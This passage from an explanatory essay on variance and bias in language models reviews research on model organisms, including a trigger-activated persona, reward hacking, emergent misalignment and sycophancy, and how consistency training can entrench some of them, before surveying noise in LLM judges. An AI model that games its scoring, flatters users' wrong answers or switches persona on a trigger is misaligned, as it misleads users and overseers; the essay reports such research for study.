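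Some of the damage may be a general loss of ability, since the insecure-code model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 94 to 78 percent. But most of the other fine-tuned models kept their accuracy and still contradicted themselves more than GPT-4.1 did. *your model organisms might be fried*, a 2026 research note from a team at Arcadia Alignment, also found that most model organisms had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. A commenter thought much of the note's other evidence was weak, and a developer of some of the models said their broken reasoning probably came from training them without reasoning.

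Graham and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the contradictions. Adding written reasoning to the training examples made three models more coherent, but still much less coherent than GPT-4.1. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data fully restored coherence in two models that had learned to give left-wing or right-wing answers about economics. They did not try this mixture on the insecure-code model. Ordinary data may not always be enough, because a version of the Hitler model trained mostly on it still mixed up its own identity with the user's whenever a trigger phrase activated the persona.

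Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for the remedy. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, they found that narrow finetuning leaves marks in a model's internal states that reveal what the training was about. They suspect the marks are a form of overfitting, and mixing pretraining data into the finetuning data removed most of them.

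Researchers built model organisms to study models that consistently pursue the wrong goal, and they usually report how often these models misbehave. That rate alone doesn't show whether the errors are mostly bias or mostly variance. A rate of 40 percent could come from a model with a fixed bad goal that shows in some situations, or from one that adopts a different character on each run. Researchers can distinguish the two only by asking the same question repeatedly.

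### Training a model to agree with itself

If variance is the problem, an obvious remedy is consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers across runs or versions of a prompt. This saves the cost of having people supply correct answers, but without them the training can reinforce wrong ones.

Suppose a user asks the model to confirm a wrong solution, and that agreeing counts as 1 and correcting the user, the right response, counts as 0. If the model agrees 70 percent of the time, its squared bias is 0.49, its variance is 0.21 and its total error is 0.70. Training the model to always give its most common response would remove the variance but raise the total error to 1. The same training would reduce the error of a model that agreed 30 percent of the time from 0.30 to 0.

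In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this danger with seven training methods and 108 model organisms, built from open-weight models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Each organism had one of four faults. The table shows how often further training made the fault rarer. It also shows the average change with one of the stronger methods, which trains a model to have the same hidden states for a prompt with and without a misleading cue.

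| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer, all methods | Average change with hidden-state training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | 72% | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in reviews | 50% | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer) | 25% | +18.8 |

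Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers all followed much the same template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many different forms. The training answers produced by a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

The study included a control in which models were trained on one of their own answers per prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. This reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment about as often as the consistency methods did, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on self-generated text rather than from favoring the usual answer. Unlike several methods that selected or revised answers, the control did not increase sycophancy. The study measured how often models misbehaved, not how much their answers varied,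 so it shows that consistency training can make a fault more frequent but not how much variance it removed.

The effect of the consistency methods depends greatly on the model they start from. Earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with the same hidden-state method, but they used ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly sound. Africa and Mani's model organisms were already sycophantic, so the answers they learned to reproduce were often sycophantic too. The consistency methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models without instruction training, but changed it by an average of only −0.2 points in the instruction-trained versions.

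## Why noise has been studied less than bias

The claim that researchers have neglected noise in model judgments rests on three different comparisons. Ng and colleagues called this noise "less discussed" than noise in inputs, training data and prompts, but gave no count. In McKinsey Quarterly, the introduction to an interview with Kahneman and Sibony mentions "much more research on bias than on noise", but it refers to human judgment. Yagubyan compares bias and noise in LLM judges, and calls bias the "better-studied issue". The third comparison is the one to test, namely whether researchers have paid less attention to how much models' verdicts vary than to how far they lean in one direction.

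### Testing the claim

There seems to be no published count that settles whether noise has been studied less than bias. The closest is a review of medical research. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used LLM judges, of which 13 tested for any kind of bias. Three tested whether the order of the material mattered, two whether judges favoured their own model family, and one whether they treated demographic groups differently. None tested whether scores stayed stable over time.

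The review's list of tests does not include repeating an identical prompt, so it cannot show how many studies did this. The checks that Li and colleagues propose for every medical judge have the same gap. A hospital would change the order of the material, change the scoring scale and see whether longer answers scored higher, but it would not repeat the same prompt, although a later step does cover stability over time. Someone could produce a first real count by rereading the 49 studies and noting which ones repeated a prompt. Nothing in the review shows that bias gets enough attention either, since 36 of the studies did not test for it.

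Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions. Some don't even report the variation across simple reruns. MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI research skills, give a standard error across repeated runs, but SWE-bench gives scores without an uncertainty interval. This is good evidence that benchmark makers measure noise poorly. Messing did not count how many of them test for bias, however, so the survey is not evidence that they neglect noise more than bias.

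Research on LLM judges, at least in its early years, supports the claim better. Yagubyan reports that studies documented judges' preferences for the first answer, long answers and their own writing, usually with one trial per condition. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) catalogued twelve types of judge bias, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) looked for further types in 26 judges that handle images as well as text. According to Yagubyan, attempts to improve judges also concentrated on bias.

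However, Yagubyan's review covers only a handful of papers and understates what some of them did. Yagubyan says that *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) did not measure variation between runs, then names it as the closest comparison because it also measured inconsistency. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite the same paper among their evidence that judges repeat more than 95 percent of their verdicts at a temperature of zero but as few as 70 percent at a temperature of 1.

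Work on noise has also grown quickly. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) lists several direct measurements of variation between runs, starting with a 2024 study of locally run judges that found no variation at a temperature of zero but a lot at higher temperatures. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) examines bias and repeatability together in judges of computer code. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tell researchers to repeat their experiments and, where scores vary between runs, to report the spread for each item. Norman and colleagues measured both bias and noise in a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 verdicts. They note that surveys of the field already list inconsistency across prompts and runs as a known failure.

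The claim was probably true of research on LLM judges in 2023 and 2024. It is much harder to defend for 2026.

Researchers may have good reason to study noise less than bias, which could be the larger problem. In Norman and colleagues' tests at a temperature of zero, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect. Yet when choosing between two answers, they departed from an even split between the first and second positions by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. For these two judges at this setting, a researcher would have learned more from swapping the order of the answers than from repeating the question. The relative size of noise and bias could easily be different at a temperature of 1 or with several models as judges.

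### Causes and statistics

Nobody seems to have asked researchers why they chose to study bias, so every explanation for the gap is partly conjecture. The best known comes from Kahneman, who told Nesterak that bias has an "explanatory charisma" that noise lacks. If an employer rejects a woman because she is a woman, people can recognise bias in that one decision and name its cause. They can't do this with noise, which is visible only across a set of decisions.

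In this example, an outsider who sees one rejection can't tell whether the employer had some other reason, and would usually need to compare many applications to find out. This doesn't weaken Kahneman's explanation much, because it concerns what catches people's attention rather than what they can prove, and a suspected cause is enough to make a story.

The idea that noise is studied less because detecting it requires statistics fits LLM judges less well. Detecting position bias also requires statistics, since a judge may prefer the first of two answers because it is better. Norman and colleagues had to show thousands of pairs in both orders to measure this bias. Researchers who do this kind of work are unlikely to be put off studying noise by the statistics involved.

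A bias gives researchers a more specific problem to study than noise does. Position bias has a name, a suspected cause and an obvious remedy, which is to swap the order of the answers. Rerun noise also has causes, in random draws and rounding, but knowing them doesn't let researchers predict which verdict will change or in which direction. Kahneman offered his account to explain the neglect of noise in human judgment, and applying it to research on language models is a guess.

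### The noiseless algorithm

A second explanation is that people thought algorithms had no noise to study. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) states that "Algorithms eliminate noise". Sunstein argues that an algorithm treats identical cases alike, and that it may also reduce bias because it relies on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its inputs or the thing it predicts reflect discrimination.

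Sunstein had in mind algorithms like the one in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) that predicts which defendants are too risky to release on bail. Human judges did badly with the highest-risk cases. If the strictest judges had been strict only with the riskiest defendants, they could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing only 48.2 percent as many people. Sunstein calls the algorithm less biased than the judges and "not at all noisy". A fixed formula that turns a defendant's record into a risk score has no noise, but generative models do, as *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) also points out.

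*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice in the Michigan Law Review, objects that even ordinary machine learning is not noiseless in the way a written rule is. A programmer who writes a rule knows what it will do, but a learning program derives its own rules from examples, and if those examples come from noisy people, it may learn their noise. Suppose a harsh judge happened to hear most of the cases in which the burglar had a tattoo. A program trained on a small set of these sentences might learn that tattoos call for longer terms and apply this to every tattooed burglar. One could call the program noisy because it copies accidental variation, or noiseless because it copies that variation consistently, in which case it has turned noise into bias.

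Although Sunstein's view is well documented, there is little evidence that it influenced AI research. The article appeared in a law journal. Engineers who build language models know that the models sample their outputs, because they set the temperature themselves. Ng and colleagues knew the idea from Kahneman's book and still expected to find noise.

The narrower belief that a temperature of zero makes reruns unnecessary led two teams not to measure noise. Romanou and colleagues expected reruns to hardly differ, and Hua and colleagues trusted greedy decoding. This is the best-documented reason why noise has been studied less, although two cases do not show how common it is.

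### Law and money

Bias can harm groups that the law protects, which gives courts, regulators and journalists a reason to look for it. Ng and colleagues mention two programs with well-documented bias against minorities and young people: COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, and a database of suspected gang members that London's police used until 2022. Noise also leads to unequal treatment, but the people it harms don't form an identifiable group. A burglar who gets seven years where another judge would have given three can't point to a group that suffered the same way.

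This probably explains some of the public interest in biased AI. It is a poor explanation for research on LLM judges, where the most familiar biases concern the order and length of answers, which no law prohibits. Even in medicine, Li and colleagues found more tests for position bias than for demographic bias.

The two kinds of harm also overlap. The Michigan Law Review notice points out that if only some officials discriminate, the result can be pattern noise. Its example is caste discrimination in the United States, where many people wouldn't recognise the signs of caste, so an applicant's chances would depend on which interviewer they met. A researcher studying this would probably classify it as bias.

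Cost is another plausible reason, since measuring noise requires repeated runs. Yagubyan's main experiment took 8,700 calls, 50 times as many as a single pass. But short judgments are cheap. If each call had 2,000 input tokens, the input for the whole experiment would have cost about $5 at the prices Norman and colleagues list for these models. Cost better explains why researchers might avoid repeated tests of agents, where a single task can take many model calls, or full crossed experiments like Messing's.

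Bias tests need extra calls too, because showing each pair in both orders takes twice as many. Many of them also need the right answers, which are more expensive than calls. To find out whether a judge marks medical advice too generously, researchers have to pay doctors to mark it as well. Thirteen of the studies in Li and colleagues' review used no human experts, and the rest used a median of three. Those 13 teams could still have measured noise by running their judges again.

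Noise can be measured without an answer key, but this advantage over bias is smaller for LLM judges because position bias can also be measured without one. If a judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap positions, something is wrong whichever answer is better. That may be one reason researchers have studied position bias so much. No source documents any influence of law or cost on what researchers chose to study, and cost could have favored studying either noise or bias.

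### Noise under other names

Noise appears neglected partly because researchers use other names for it. Norman and colleagues measure noise but call it test–retest reliability. *MARO* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, reviews a series of papers on "run-to-run variance". Others write about consistency, robustness, uncertainty or non-determinism, so a search for "noise" would miss most of this work.

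The same search would also return papers on other subjects. One paper in *MARO*'s review uses "noise" for random variation between versions of a model saved at different points in training. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, the word refers to spelling and punctuation. Searching for "reliability" would have the same problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides reliability into four parts, none of which requires asking the same judge the same question twice: agreement with correct labels, resistance to bias, independence of different judges' errors, and a clear record of how the judge reached its verdict.

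Critics raised a similar objection to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book. Prospect's *Signal failure* quotes one author's claim to have "discovered a new continent" and adds, "Tell that to the statisticians." The generalizability theory that Messing and Kishore use to divide up variance dates from a 1972 book on behavioural measurements.

The objection is fair, but using different names also causes a problem. One team may measure reruns, another rewordings and a third disagreement between models, and each may report its result as the judge's reliability. Readers can't add these figures up or tell which is the largest. For example, Norman and colleagues' repeatability scores and Li and colleagues' stability over time describe the same judge on different timescales, and after an update a judge could do well on repeatability but badly on stability.

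### When spelling mistakes register as bias

A study of bias can go wrong if it ignores noise. *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, tested judges that measure social bias in text. The researchers used 42 questions designed to provoke stereotypes. In one, two employees are working a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. Only the employees' names are given. The researchers combined each question with 91 pairs of names from seven countries, making 3,822 cases, and had a small Llama model write a response to each.

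Four judges then decided whether each response supported the first person, supported the second or stayed neutral. A response that takes a side counts as biased, since nothing in the case justifies choosing either person. About half of the responses were neutral.

Next, the researchers damaged the responses without changing their meaning. They made separate versions with typing errors, with informal spellings such as "u" for "you", and with missing punctuation and capitals, plus one version that combined all three. Another version added words such as "lah" and "yaar" from other varieties of English. They compared each judge's verdicts on the damaged and clean text. The table shows the results at the level of damage they consider realistic. The last column is the net change as a share of all 3,822 responses.

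| Judge | Flip rate, typing errors | Flip rate, combined | Neutral to biased, combined | Biased to neutral, combined | Change in measured bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 10.7% | 12.3% | 288 | 0 | +7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 6.3% | 178 | 19 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 28 | 38 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 1.8% | 36 | 22 | +0.4 |

The remaining flips went from one person to the other, which leaves the measured amount of bias unchanged.

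The random spelling mistakes changed Llama's verdicts in only one direction, from neutral to biased, and raised the share of responses it judged biased from about 45 to 52 percent. If the mistakes had merely made the verdicts more erratic, changes in the two directions would have roughly cancelled out over thousands of responses. Three further sets of random errors gave similar results, with 253 to 288 verdicts changing from neutral to biased and at most four changing the other way. The effect appeared in 41 of the 42 questions, so a few odd questions did not cause it.

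Someone who used this judge to compare an edited newspaper with an unedited internet forum could find more bias in the forum even if both said the same things. The errors would also change the mix of biases found. Across the four judges, the combined errors created 102 biased verdicts about religion, 101 about disability and 39 about gender. Rerunning the judge would not expose the problem, because a judge that uses greedy decoding usually repeats its verdict on the same misspelled text.

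The researchers suggest that a judge must weigh a whole response to call it neutral, but can pick a side from one surviving fragment. They did not test this explanation. Even on clean text, Llama chose the second person about twice as often as the first, and of the 288 neutral verdicts that changed, 258 went to the second person. The errors may therefore have strengthened an existing position bias more than they created an impression of prejudice. The researchers did not check whether the chosen person was the one a stereotype would pick out, and a name could not show this for a category such as disability.

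The combined version also contains more errors than "realistic" suggests. It altered 47 percent of words, while the researchers cite evidence that about a quarter of the words in text messages depart from standard spelling. Typing errors alone altered 27 percent, which is closer to that figure, and still raised Llama's measured bias by 6.2 points.

The paper advises researchers to test their judge with several mild kinds of error at once and report how much the measured bias changes, but it offers no formula for correcting the measurements. Researchers could add errors to a sample of clean texts and subtract the resulting shift from the final figure, though this would work only if the artificial errors resembled the real ones. Choosing a judge that is less sensitive to errors is simpler. Gemma's measured bias hardly changed, and it is a fairly small model that anyone can download.

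A single clean run can't remove a judge's ordinary inconsistency, although the researchers say that comparing each judge with its own clean verdict does. Greedy decoding limits the problem for the three judges that ran locally. GPT-5.4 ran on OpenAI's service, and only 79 of its verdicts changed, with no clear lean in either direction. Plain reruns could also produce that pattern. Judging the 3,822 clean responses a second time would show how many of the changes had anything to do with spelling.
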